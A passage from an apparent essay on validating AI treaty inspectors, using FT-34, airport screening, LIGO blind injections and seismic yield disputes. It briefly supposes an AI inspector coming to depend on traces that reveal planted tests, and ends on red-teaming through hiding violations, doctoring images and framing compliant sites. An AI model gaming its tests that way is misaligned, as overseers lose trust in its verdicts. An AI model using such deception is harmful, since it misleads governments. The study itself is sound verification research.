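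The remedy is to have the rival contribute test cases for that kind of cheating, since it has every reason to imagine the worst. But the rival may hesitate to reveal what it knows. If American intelligence has learned of a particular Chinese method, submitting a test case that copies it would reveal this to Beijing. The Americans could hide the case among dozens of other methods, which is easy in simulation but expensive with mock objects. The Americans could also abuse the right to contribute by submitting fakes so exotic that no inspector could catch them, to discredit a system they dislike. Requiring contributors to be able to build any fake they submit would rule out the worst of these.

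A reciprocal treaty weakens the motive to rig the test, because both states rely on the same inspector. If China left out a method of cheating so that the inspector would never learn to recognise it, the United States could use that method too. Reciprocity gives no protection when only one side has the materials or skill to use the method. A rival also cannot contribute a method it has never thought of.

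## What do planted violations reveal?

To plant a violation, testers stage one among real or realistic cases and do not tell the inspector which case it is. As in a joint test, the testers know the right answer. Human inspectors may work more carefully than usual in a joint test because they know it is a test, but a planted violation gives them less warning.

Airport security staff and physicists routinely plant false cases. But in arms control, the best evidence comes from a 1967 trial in which American officers tried to tell real nuclear weapons from fakes.

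### Field Test 34

In the 1960s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union dismantle some of their nuclear weapons and transfer the uranium to peaceful use, with the United States giving up 60,000 kilograms and the Soviet Union 40,000. American officials wanted to know whether they could convince Soviet inspectors that the weapons were real without showing them how the weapons worked. The Cloudgap programme studied this question in its last experiment, Field Test 34 (FT-34), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*.

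The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports the results of a test in which workers at four nuclear plants took apart 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes between June and October 1967. The 26 inspectors, all but one serving military officers, worked in teams of two or four. They had to call each object real or fake, and the organisers told them to call it real unless they had evidence that it was fake.

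Teams had different levels of access. At the lowest level, they could only weigh a weapon and measure its outside, with tape over its markings and doors. At the second, they could also look through open doors and use Geiger counters. The third level added cameras and instruments that identify radioactive materials, and the fourth added X-ray plates.

The organisers built four designs of fake, each meant to survive a certain level of scrutiny. A hollow practice bomb with a ball of plutonium in its nose would fool anyone who saw only the outside, but an open door would reveal the fake. An artillery shell held a bar that was half uranium-235 and half uranium-238, which the radiation instruments should have detected. A training bomb with a cylinder of uranium-235 bolted inside should have failed only on the X-ray. The organisers expected the last fake, a converted warhead from a Hawk anti-aircraft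 missile, to pass at every level.

Here a miss is a fake that the inspectors called real, and a false alarm is a real weapon that they called fake.

| Access level | Fakes caught | Miss rate | Real weapons called real | False-positive rate | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside only | 3% | 97% | 85% | 15% | 34 |
| 2. Open doors, Geiger counters | 40% | 60% | 90% | 10% | 41 |
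| 3. Cameras, radiation instruments | 53% | 47% | 92% | 8% | 60 |
| 4. X-ray plates | 62% | 38% | 95% | 5% | 112 |

Both errors fell as access grew, which moving the threshold could not have achieved.

Inspectors were told to call a weapon real unless they had evidence against it, which probably explains much of the 97% miss rate at the lowest level. Those who saw only the outside of a good fake had no such evidence, so they passed it. If they had been told to call every weapon fake unless it was proved real, the same inspectors would probably have caught most of the fakes but also rejected most of the real weapons. An error rate measured under one burden of proof therefore does not apply to a treaty that uses another.

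More surprisingly, inspectors at this level still called 15% of the real weapons fake. The percentages correspond to seven accusations, six of them against real weapons. The agency attributed some of these calls to guesswork and complained that inspectors sometimes gave questionable reasons. With X-rays, 20 of 22 accusations were right, but that rate depends on 44% of the test objects being fakes. If only one object in a hundred were fake, the same inspectors with the same X-rays would be right in about 11% of their accusations.

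### What 720 calls are worth

The inspectors made 720 calls and got 478 of them right, or 66%. This was a much smaller test than 720 independent calls would have been, because many of the 72 objects were near-copies of one another. They came in only nine distinct shapes: five types of real weapon and the four designs of fake. Once a team had recognised one hollow practice bomb, it could easily recognise the next. When inspectors saw the X-ray of a shape for the second time, they checked that it matched the first and did not fill in the form again.

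The percentages in the table also fit a total of 288 calls, 72 at each level. The other 432 are probably calls that teams made at lower levels before moving up to their final level, which would mean that the same people judged the same object several times.

The mix of fakes matters even more than their number. The organisers expected inspectors to catch none of the fakes at the first level, then 25%, 50% and 75%, because each increase in access was supposed to expose one more design. The actual rates were different but also rose with access. If all 32 fakes had been Hawk warheads, the detection rate might have stayed close to zero even with X-rays, while if all had been hollow practice bombs, it might have approached 100% at the second level. The 62% detection rate is therefore specific to this set of fakes, and a Soviet weapons designer could have built different ones.

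The agency concluded that team size made little difference overall. At the third level, with cameras and radiation instruments, four-man teams caught 75% of the fakes and two-man teams caught 31%, but that gap may be due to chance because there were so few designs. With X-rays, both team sizes caught the same share.

After the test, five teams of specialists from American nuclear laboratories judged the same nine shapes on paper. They first had to decide whether each object *could be* real, using only data from the field test. At the lowest level of information, they caught none of the fakes and made no false alarms. They then had to decide whether each object *was* real, using anything they knew about weapon design, and they caught 15% of the fakes but called 4% of the real weapons fake. False alarms are expected to rise as inspectors catch more fakes, but the difference here was only three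 fakes and one false alarm, too few to estimate how fast they rise. When the specialists received data from complete access to the disassembly, they got every call right. Some were still only 99% sure, because a small change in a weapon's dimensions, which no visual inspection would reveal, can reduce its yield.

### The price of a closer look

The number of pieces of classified information that inspectors could have picked up during the whole process, shown in the last column of the table, more than triples. Most of the increase comes from the X-rays, which raised the number of secrets exposed during weapon inspections from 6 to 58. (The totals count some secrets more than once. The inspectors with the most access could have learned 60 separate secrets, and those with the least could have learned 33.) Some leaks were hard to foresee. Inspectors deduced the dimensions of weapon cores from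 the empty containers used to ship them, and one team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area and could learn a secret by analyzing it.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that a purpose-built plant could cut the number of secrets exposed at the lowest level of access from 34 to one. But inspectors at that level missed 97% of the fakes. The agency recommended complete access to the destruction process for anyone who wanted reasonable certainty that the weapons were real, but no rival would grant it.

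An AI inspector might ease this conflict by examining the X-rays and reporting only its verdict. But the inspecting side would then have to trust a machine on its rival's premises, and the other half of FT-34 is discouraging on that point.

### Rigged instruments

Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear plants, had doubted from the start that the field test was worthwhile. According to the Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), the US government had decided that it would not matter whether the dismantled weapons were real, as long as each side gave up the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium. If so, the inspectors' checks of that material in the laboratories mattered more than their checks of the weapons, but they did far worse in the laboratories.

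The inspectors performed or watched 504 laboratory operations, and the plants' own staff secretly falsified 187 of them. In the simpler tricks, technicians swapped one chemical for a weaker or stronger one while the inspectors looked on. In others, the staff remotely adjusted a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, so that a sample seemed to contain 2% more uranium-235 than it did. In one version, the inspectors installed a filament coated with their own sample, but the instrument heated a different, hidden one.

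The officers who served as inspectors caught 7 of the 187 falsifications, or about 4%, and at least four of those catches were luck. In three cases a rigged instrument malfunctioned and showed less iron than the inspectors could see in their flasks. In another, a technician who did not know about the deception mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part overnight. Three professional scientists from the Oak Ridge plant then served as inspectors. They worked more slowly than the officers and listed ways someone might be cheating them, but they detected none of their 12 falsifications. With so few falsifications, that result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 22%, so it doesn't prove that the scientists were worse than the officers.

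An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this weakness. The officers operated the mass spectrometer as well as the laboratory's technicians did, and would have scored well on genuine samples. They failed because they trusted an instrument that belonged to someone else. Even an AI inspector with a good record on test cases could fail in the same way if the inspected side controlled the building that housed its sensors. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that inspectors use their own laboratories or send the samples home.

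### False guns in real luggage

Everyone at FT-34 knew they were taking part in an exercise. Many airports instead test baggage screeners with planted images during their ordinary work. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and tells them the result. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

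Planted violations also change the behaviour they measure. People who almost never see a weapon become less inclined to report one, and frequent fake guns counteract this. An airport that uses them is therefore measuring how well screeners detect guns when they expect to see them regularly, and the detection rate might fall if the airport stopped. Rarely encountering violations would not make an AI with fixed settings less likely to raise an alarm, but it could make the officials who review its alarms less likely to believe them.

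Screeners at the airport that the researchers studied caught 88% of the false images. The researchers asked 51 of the screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images were. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. Most of these images showed loose items in trays. Of the tray images, 65% had at least one of these problems, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

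If, in the worst case, screeners caught every unrealistic image, their 88% average would mean that they caught about 82% of the realistic ones and missed about 18%, rather than 12%.

A false image also tests only the person looking at it. The gun always appears on the screen, even if the scanner would have missed a real gun in the same place. To test the scanner as well, someone has to carry an object through the checkpoint.

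American investigators test airport screeners by posing as passengers and trying to get simulated weapons and explosives past them. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the latest audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had found serious vulnerabilities. The investigators asked whether the government had let passengers keep their shoes on before its scanners could reliably find threats hidden in them.

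The report did not include a failure rate. The department had classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them in the leadership of the Transportation Security Administration, the agency that runs the checkpoints. Nearly five months after the audit, that agency had not submitted its required response. There may be good reasons to keep a method of getting a bomb onto an aircraft secret, but if one department can keep an embarrassing result from the agency that needs it, two rival governments should agree on who will receive the results before anyone plants a violation.

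### LIGO's sealed envelope

Physicists have tried a method closer to what rivals would need, in which a few people share a secret and seal a record of it in advance. LIGO is a pair of American observatories that look for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced when very heavy stars collide. On 16 September 2010 they picked up a strong signal that looked like such a collision. According to LIGO's account, the scientists had agreed beforehand to let a few colleagues secretly add false signals to the data. The number added, which could be none, one or several, was recorded in a sealed envelope.

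For six months, hundreds of scientists treated the signal as possibly real. They estimated that noise would produce a signal like it about once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

The analysts found the planted event, but not every method detected it. Hayama (2011) reported that in a second search, designed to notice any sudden burst, noise was estimated to produce such an event about once in 3.3 years. That search counted an event as a detection only if noise would produce one like it at most once in eight years, so it recorded no detection. A single planted event gives almost no information about an error rate, but this one showed that the verdict depended on the choice of method and threshold.

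The analysts had concluded that two black holes had collided in the direction of the constellation Canis Major. According to the envelope, the planted signal imitated a collision between a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. The mismatch arose because the people who planted the signal had used old software with two errors in it. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the right answers. As with the leaking neutrons at Menzingen, the people who build a test case can be wrong about what it contains.

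### How two rivals could plant violations

Suppose the United States and China share an AI inspector and want to test it with planted violations. Neither can safely plant them alone. If China stages violations on its own territory without American involvement, it can later claim that a real violation was staged. If the United States adds false evidence to the data about Chinese sites, it could use the same method to frame China.

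The two countries could instead appoint a joint group of perhaps three officials from each side. Only this group would know the plan. The people who run the inspector and those who must respond to its alarms would know that violations are planted, but not when or where. A random draw that neither side can control, like the one for choosing test cases, would pick the site and date. The group would then either add a simulated signal to the inspector's data or have a physical object placed at the site.

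A scheme that plants violations should also stage some innocent events that look suspicious, such as a large mining blast. If it planted only violations, it would measure only misses, and a state that fears a false accusation would not learn how likely one is. FT-34 could measure false alarms because it included 40 real weapons.

LIGO's paper envelope would not be enough for rivals, who might suspect someone of swapping its contents. A digital commitment solves this with a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to find a second file that gives the same string. The group writes down its plan, adds a long random number and calculates:

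commitment = hash(plan + random number)

Before the planned date, both governments sign the commitment, a string that looks like gibberish to them. After the inspector gives its verdict, the group reveals the plan and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches the signed string, the plan existed before they signed and nobody has changed it since.

The random number prevents anyone from guessing the plan. A plan containing only "site 412, 9 May" is one of 365,000 possibilities in a treaty with 1,000 sites, and a laptop could try them all in seconds. With a long random number added, there are far too many combinations to try.

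A commitment proves only that someone wrote the plan in advance, not that the plan was harmless or that anyone carried it out as written. After revealing a physical planted violation, the two sides would therefore have to visit the site together and find everything the plan listed and nothing more.

### A real violation excused as a plant

When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave, on 14 September 2015, many of the scientists who heard about it assumed it was another fake. In *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, Evans considers this natural, since false signals were routine and nobody had ever observed a real one. Riles, a physicist at the University of Michigan, remembered a conference call on which a colleague announced that the people in charge of secretly planting signals had not planted any. Another scientist very slowly asked him to confirm it.

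Unlike the physicists, who had no reason to lie to each other, a state caught cheating would have a strong reason to claim that the violation was a drill. The commitment is the main protection against this, because the state could not backdate the signature on a plan. But it could prepare an alibi by filing a plan for a staged violation at the site where it intended to cheat, or by filing plans for every site and revealing only the one it needed.

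Joint authorship and the random draw make the first trick difficult. If the group stages violations at 20 of 1,000 sites each year, it has a 2% chance of picking the site where a state is really cheating, and the date would have to match too. To prevent the second trick, the two sides can fix the number of commitments at, say, 50 a year and reveal them all at the end of the year. Thirty of them would read "nothing staged", so nobody could tell from the number of commitments how many staged violations to expect.

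Planted violations can also make honest officials too relaxed. In the earlier 1,000-site example, an inspector that catches 90% of violations and is right in half of its alarms raises about nine alarms. Twenty plants would add 18 alarms, so only one alarm in six would point to a real violation. Officials who had sat through several drills might respond slowly to the next alarm. In a talk on its first discoveries, LIGO (2017) said the same uncertainty had helped its scientists, because the possibility of a plant gave them a reason to doubt whatever they wanted to believe about a signal. But those physicists had months to spare, and such doubt is less obviously good for a government that may have days.

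### A plant that starts a crisis

During the 2010 exercise, LIGO sent alerts to astronomers, who used several telescopes and a satellite to look for the afterglow of a collision that had never happened. They lost some observing time. If planted evidence led an AI inspector to report that China was moving undeclared warheads, the United States could respond by raising the alert level of its own forces. Chinese officials who didn't know about the planted evidence would see only the American response.

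Rivals therefore can't keep the secret for six months. They could agree that each government must ask the joint group whether a case was staged before acting on an alarm or making it public, and that the group must answer within hours. This would shorten the test of how people respond to alarms, since nobody would find out how the two governments would have behaved in the second week. The group could also suspend all planted violations during a crisis and tell both governments, so they would know to take every alarm seriously.

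Outsiders are harder to manage, because if the group parks a mock missile launcher in a field, a third country's satellite or a commercial imaging company may photograph it and publish the picture before the group can explain. Adding a simulated signal to the inspector's data avoids this problem, since outsiders have nothing to photograph, but it also tests less. Like the false guns at airports, it does not test whether the sensor would have detected a real launcher, or whether someone had rigged the sensor, which was how the laboratories defeated the inspectors in FT-34.

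### Plants that are too easy to find

Evans wrote that LIGO's secretly planted signals were "only blind by convention", because any member of the collaboration who broke the rules could find evidence of them. In 2015, he checked a signal for such evidence by comparing 30 recordings from along the detector's control system with what a genuine signal should have produced, and found nothing out of place. When he repeated the comparison on a signal that colleagues had deliberately added through the control system, the difference was obvious.

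Such traces help rivals disprove a false claim that a violation was staged, but an AI inspector that could read them might catch every planted violation without learning anything about real ones. If it also learned from feedback on its verdicts, it could come to depend on the traces. The joint group should therefore keep its records of added signals on a separate system that the inspector can't reach.

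The plants themselves may also contain clues, like the gun that passes through a shoe. The two sides can check by asking outside experts, or a second AI trained for the purpose, to pick out the plants from ordinary data. If the experts or the AI do no better than chance, the plants probably have no obvious flaw. Nobody can run the same check against real violations, because hardly any have been confirmed.

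Planted violations can also be harder to find than real cheating. The organisers of FT-34 designed the laboratory falsifications to be undetectable, and the staff who ran the instruments cooperated fully. A state that cheated in a hurry, or hid the scheme from most of its technicians, might be caught far more often than 4% of the time.

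## What can be learned from declared weapons and tests?

An AI inspector can also practise on declared systems, which are weapons, sites or tests that their owner has identified to the other side. Rivals have thousands of declared weapons, bases and test sites. Planting violations takes staging, secrecy and some risk, whereas declared systems are real, so they require no mock-ups and nobody can object that they are unrealistic.

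Declared systems are mostly useful for calibration, which has two meanings. Calibrating an instrument means correcting it against known values, as a shopkeeper does by putting a one-kilogram weight on the scales. Calibrating a probability means making stated confidence match observed frequency. If an AI inspector reports an 80% chance of a violation at each of a hundred sites, about 80 of the sites should turn out to have violations. For more than a decade, the US government's estimates of the size of Soviet nuclear tests were probably poorly calibrated in both senses, and the government used them to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating.

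### A formula made in Nevada

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations worldwide detect explosions of that size, so everyone agreed that the Soviet Union had set off nuclear explosions, unlike in the Lop Nur dispute. The argument was about how big they were.

To estimate a yield, analysts measured the compressional waves that travel through the deep Earth and turned their size into a magnitude, averaged over many stations. They then converted the magnitude into a yield with a formula:

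magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + bias correction

Analysts find *A* and *B* from explosions of known yield. The US government kept its values secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a formula for large explosions in which *B* is 0.8.

The known explosions were mostly American tests in Nevada, with some French ones from the Sahara. Nevada is a poor substitute for Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had its main test site. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, because the region is geologically young and active. Hot rock absorbs much of the compressional waves' energy. The rock under Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there.

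Call this extra magnitude *b*. A Soviet explosion of yield *Y* then has a magnitude of *A* + *B* log(*Y*) + *b*. An analyst who leaves out the correction looks for the yield that would give the same magnitude in Nevada:

*A* + *B* log(estimated yield) = *A* + *B* log(*Y*) + *b*

Cancelling *A* and dividing by *B* gives log(estimated yield) = log(*Y*) + *b*/*B*, so

estimated yield / true yield = 10^(*b*/*B*)

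American scientists had already seen this error in one of their own tests. In 1965 they exploded a device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island with cold rock beneath it. Its announced yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300, or 3.75 times as much, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). With *B* at 0.8, that corresponds to a bias of about 0.46. The scientists could recognise the error because they knew the bomb's yield, but they had no such figure for the Soviet tests.

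The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan after 1978 had magnitudes of about 6.2. Evernden and Marsh's formula turns that one magnitude into very different yields, depending on the bias:

| Bias subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

### Half a correction

Both countries began observing the treaty in 1976, although neither had ratified it. The US Air Force centre that monitors nuclear tests soon reported Soviet yields well over the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge.

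In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet explosion. Evernden and Marsh write that the official correction was 0.2, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4.

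Even a modest shortfall in the correction can make legal tests look like violations much more often. Suppose the true bias was 0.35. Subtracting only 0.2 leaves 0.15, which inflates every estimate by a factor of 10^(0.15/0.8), or 1.54. Suppose also that random scatter makes estimates wrong by up to a factor of two, 95% of the time, as the government then claimed. A legal 100-kiloton test would then have about a 13% chance of appearing to break the limit with the full correction, and about a 53% chance with the partial one.

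The leftover bias also makes the stated confidence too high. A range from half the estimate to twice the estimate should include the true yield 95% of the time, but it includes it only about 77% of the time.

The panel's caution had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for an accusation. It reduced the risk that the United States would miss a violation, but it produced more false alarms. A government may reasonably prefer that, but it should say so openly when it chooses the threshold. Here the preference was built into a secret formula whose output looked like a measurement.

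From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials also misunderstood what the factor of two meant. A Defense Department witness told Congress in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. That was possible but very unlikely, since a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. Van der Vink and Paine point out that such an explosion was just as likely to measure 600 or more, so a country that cheated couldn't count on the error working in its favour.

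In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating," he said. This reasoning treats the inability to verify compliance as evidence of a violation, so a government with less accurate seismometers could make a stronger accusation.

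### The case against Moscow

The accusers had a better argument, which compared Soviet tests with each other. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, pointed out that waves from two explosions at the same site pass through the same rock, so any bias affects both equally. Analysts can therefore compare the two without knowing the bias. Soviet tests at one site in Kazakhstan had roughly doubled in yield after 1978. Either the later tests were around 300 kilotons, or the Soviet Union had spent nearly three years testing at less than half the permitted yield. The Heritage Foundation found the second explanation hard to believe.

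The comparison is sound. Evernden and Marsh report that magnitudes rose from 5.8 to 6.2, which implies that yields more than tripled. But the ratio cannot establish which of the two periods had yields near 150 kilotons. To decide this, the Heritage Foundation relied on a guess about Soviet behaviour, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported other guesses that fit equally well. Yields in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may later have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site.

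The Office of Technology Assessment also applied the same method to both countries' tests. Depending on the bias correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests measured above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests. American officials knew the yields of their own tests and maintained that they were legal, so by their account the American results were false alarms. Any country that tests right up to a limit will produce some false alarms, because about half of its 150-kiloton explosions will measure slightly above 150.

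One result still supported the accusers. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest recent tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected that some remaining detail of the rock or the formula had raised this figure, and an extra 0.05 of bias would bring it down to 150. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues got an average of 150 for the six largest tests, using different magnitudes and a smaller bias.

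The most persuasive support for the Soviet side probably came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and had little to gain from a stricter test ban, yet its statisticians concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

### The explosions of 1988

The treaty's drafters had foreseen the problem. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that each side promised to describe the geology of its test sites and to declare the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two past or future explosions in each geologically distinct area. The yields had to be as close as possible to 150 kilotons and no lower than 15.

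But the two sides were to exchange this information only on ratification. The US Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately, so the Soviet Union did not hand over the data that would have reduced that doubt.

The Heritage Foundation also objected that the Soviet Union could lie. If it exploded 300 kilotons and declared 150, American analysts would conclude that the rock in Kazakhstan added another 0.24 to the magnitude (0.8 × log 2), and would raise their bias correction to match. Every later estimate would then be half the true yield, which would hide the cheating.

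The two governments therefore agreed in December 1987 to measure each other's explosions on site. The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, that September. The planned yields were between 100 and 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

The Soviet government preferred to rely on distant seismometers. *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that it would accept visitors only if their method did not expose bomb secrets. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave close to the bomb. A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) says the experiment was meant to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX.

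To measure an explosion with CORRTEX, workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. A bigger explosion sends out a faster shock wave. The US government claimed the yield estimates were accurate within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons, but this required careful preparation. If the crew misjudged the distance between bomb and cable by one metre, the estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion could be wrong by about 50 kilotons.

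In the first test, two CORRTEX readings put the American explosion at about 155 and 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit, while Soviet seismometers thousands of kilometres away gave 140, the planned yield. The State Department declared the test legal, and it probably was. Dividing 163 by CORRTEX's error factor of 1.3 gives 125, so the readings were compatible with a yield well under 150, and the treaty also tolerated one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. The result still embarrassed the United States, because the Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the method the Americans favoured had registered an American "violation".

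At Semipalatinsk, each government again took measurements close to the explosion. Separately, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used four seismic stations within 750 kilometres. They estimated a yield of 118 kilotons from waves that travel through the Earth's crust and so mostly avoid the hot rock that distorts the Nevada comparison.

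The Soviet Union also supplied the yields of five past tests, which, with the joint explosion, made six explosions of known yield. One such explosion would leave the bias uncertain by about ±0.16, allowing for errors in CORRTEX and scatter in seismic readings. Six in similar rock would reduce the uncertainty to about ±0.07, too narrow a range to include both the government's 0.2 and Evernden and Marsh's 0.45. Analysts could also apply the new correction to old recordings, so a handful of declared explosions improved the estimates for more than a decade of past tests. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it unlikely that a Soviet government that had been cheating would have offered to let Americans calibrate its site.

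Independent seismologists could not check the result because the US government refused to publish the six yields. A Soviet journal helped somewhat by publishing the yields of many older tests. A station in Norway had recorded crustal waves from four of the more recent of these, and all four yield estimates were within 30% of the published figures. But four cases are too few to rule out the method being off by more than 30% about half the time.

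In February 1990 the US government's annual report on Soviet compliance dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Negotiators had meanwhile agreed on stricter checks. The new rules required both seismic and close-in measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons, and on-site inspections for those above 35, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). The Senate gave its consent in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Aerospace Corporation.

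### Was it ever about seismology?

van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was mainly political. The Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing weapons, and a long argument over how to measure 150-kiloton explosions kept a complete test ban off the agenda. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only when the host announces a test and lets visitors drill next to it. It is useless for catching a secret one. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior arms-control post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded the method's "inherent limitations" as "virtues" for exactly this reason.

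The government also turned down chances to get better data. In 1987 members of Congress proposed placing twelve American seismic stations inside the Soviet Union. Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan and continued to complain that seismologists had too little data from Soviet territory.

Neither author was a neutral observer. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the two works should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The Heritage Foundation also had a stake, since it wanted the United States to test larger warheads and opposed ratifying the treaty even if verification became effective.

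Still, Gaffney's admission is hard to dismiss, and the political account fits the timing. The main scientific point had been available since LONGSHOT in 1965, but ratification came as the Cold War was ending. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result of the joint experiment was getting to know American physicists. Declared tests narrowed the range of bias values that an honest analyst could defend, but they couldn't make a government want to know the true value.

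### Neutrons from a closed canister

Declared missiles served a similar purpose under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead. Article VI let each country produce a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, as long as the two stages were not interchangeable. An SS-20 in its launch canister could therefore be hard to tell from an SS-25 by eye.

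American inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister instead of opening it. Plutonium gives off neutrons on its own, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The inspectors could interpret a reading because they had reference readings from missiles of known type.

The inspectors only had to tell two known missiles apart, an easier problem than most AI inspectors would face. Their readings also gave no evidence of whether an SS-20 was hidden in a forest hundreds of kilometres away.

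### Calibrating an AI on a rival's weapons

Applying these cases to AI is an inference, but a trained model could easily repeat the Nevada error. A yield-estimating AI trained only on Nevada recordings would do well on new Nevada tests, perhaps coming within a factor of 1.45, as seismologists did there with compressional waves alone. In Kazakhstan, where the bias is 0.35 to 0.45, it would overestimate yields by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. Checking the model on Nevada tests held back from training would not expose this error, and training it on a thousand more Nevada tests would increase its confidence without reducing the error.

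The same could happen to a model trained on American missile bases and used on Chinese ones, or to the Chinese warhead network, whose simulated examples started from a single public design. Countries differ in how they build weapons, guard them and park their trucks, and a model may treat any of these differences as a sign of cheating.

Seismologists could correct most of their error with one number because they understood its cause. A neural network has no such number for two governments to argue over and adjust. If it misreads Chinese bases for twenty different reasons, a few declared examples won't be enough to correct them all. Even the seismologists' corrections were valid only locally. Evernden and Marsh found a bias of 0.45 at Semipalatinsk and 0.35 at Novaya Zemlya, and using one site's value at the other would make yield estimates wrong by about a third.

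Declared weapons are most useful for revealing false alarms. If a state shows the inspector a weapon that the treaty allows, any report of a violation is a mistake, and both governments can see that. As in a joint test, if the inspector examines 59 sufficiently varied weapons without a false alarm, they can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 5%.

Declared weapons and tests are much less useful for measuring misses, because nobody was trying to hide them from the inspector. They can include things that a treaty now forbids, such as missiles awaiting destruction or tests that exceeded 150 kilotons before the limit took effect. But a cheating state might muffle its explosion or keep its missile in a barn, so the detection rate is probably higher on declared systems than on hidden ones.

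The host also chooses what to show. It could present an old model, a freshly painted launcher or a warhead with an unusual core, which would mislead the AI about what is normal. It would help if the inspecting side picked the items at random from a full list, because the host would have to doctor much of its arsenal to deceive the AI. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned a bolder remedy for test sites, in which the two countries would exchange nuclear devices of known yield.

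A second kind of measurement also makes lying harder. The hot rock under Nevada hardly weakens the seismic waves that travel along the Earth's surface. If the Soviet Union had declared a 300-kiloton test as 150 kilotons, those waves would still have indicated about 300. An AI inspector that uses only photographs has no comparable check on a false declaration.

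## What does each side learn by trying to fool the inspector?

Testing the inspector on declared weapons can't show how often it would miss a cheat who was trying to escape notice. To measure that, experts have to play the opponent and try to make the system give a wrong verdict, which security engineers call red-teaming. An AI inspector can make two kinds of error, so its owners need two separate exercises.

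In a hiding exercise, the experts try to make a violation look compliant, perhaps by putting netting over a banned launcher or altering an image before it reaches the inspector. Each success is a miss by the inspector. In a framing exercise, they try to make a compliant site look like a violation, and each success is a false alarm. Armies have long built dummy tanks and airbases for this sort of deception. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes how image generators could instead produce pictures of rocket launchers at chosen places.

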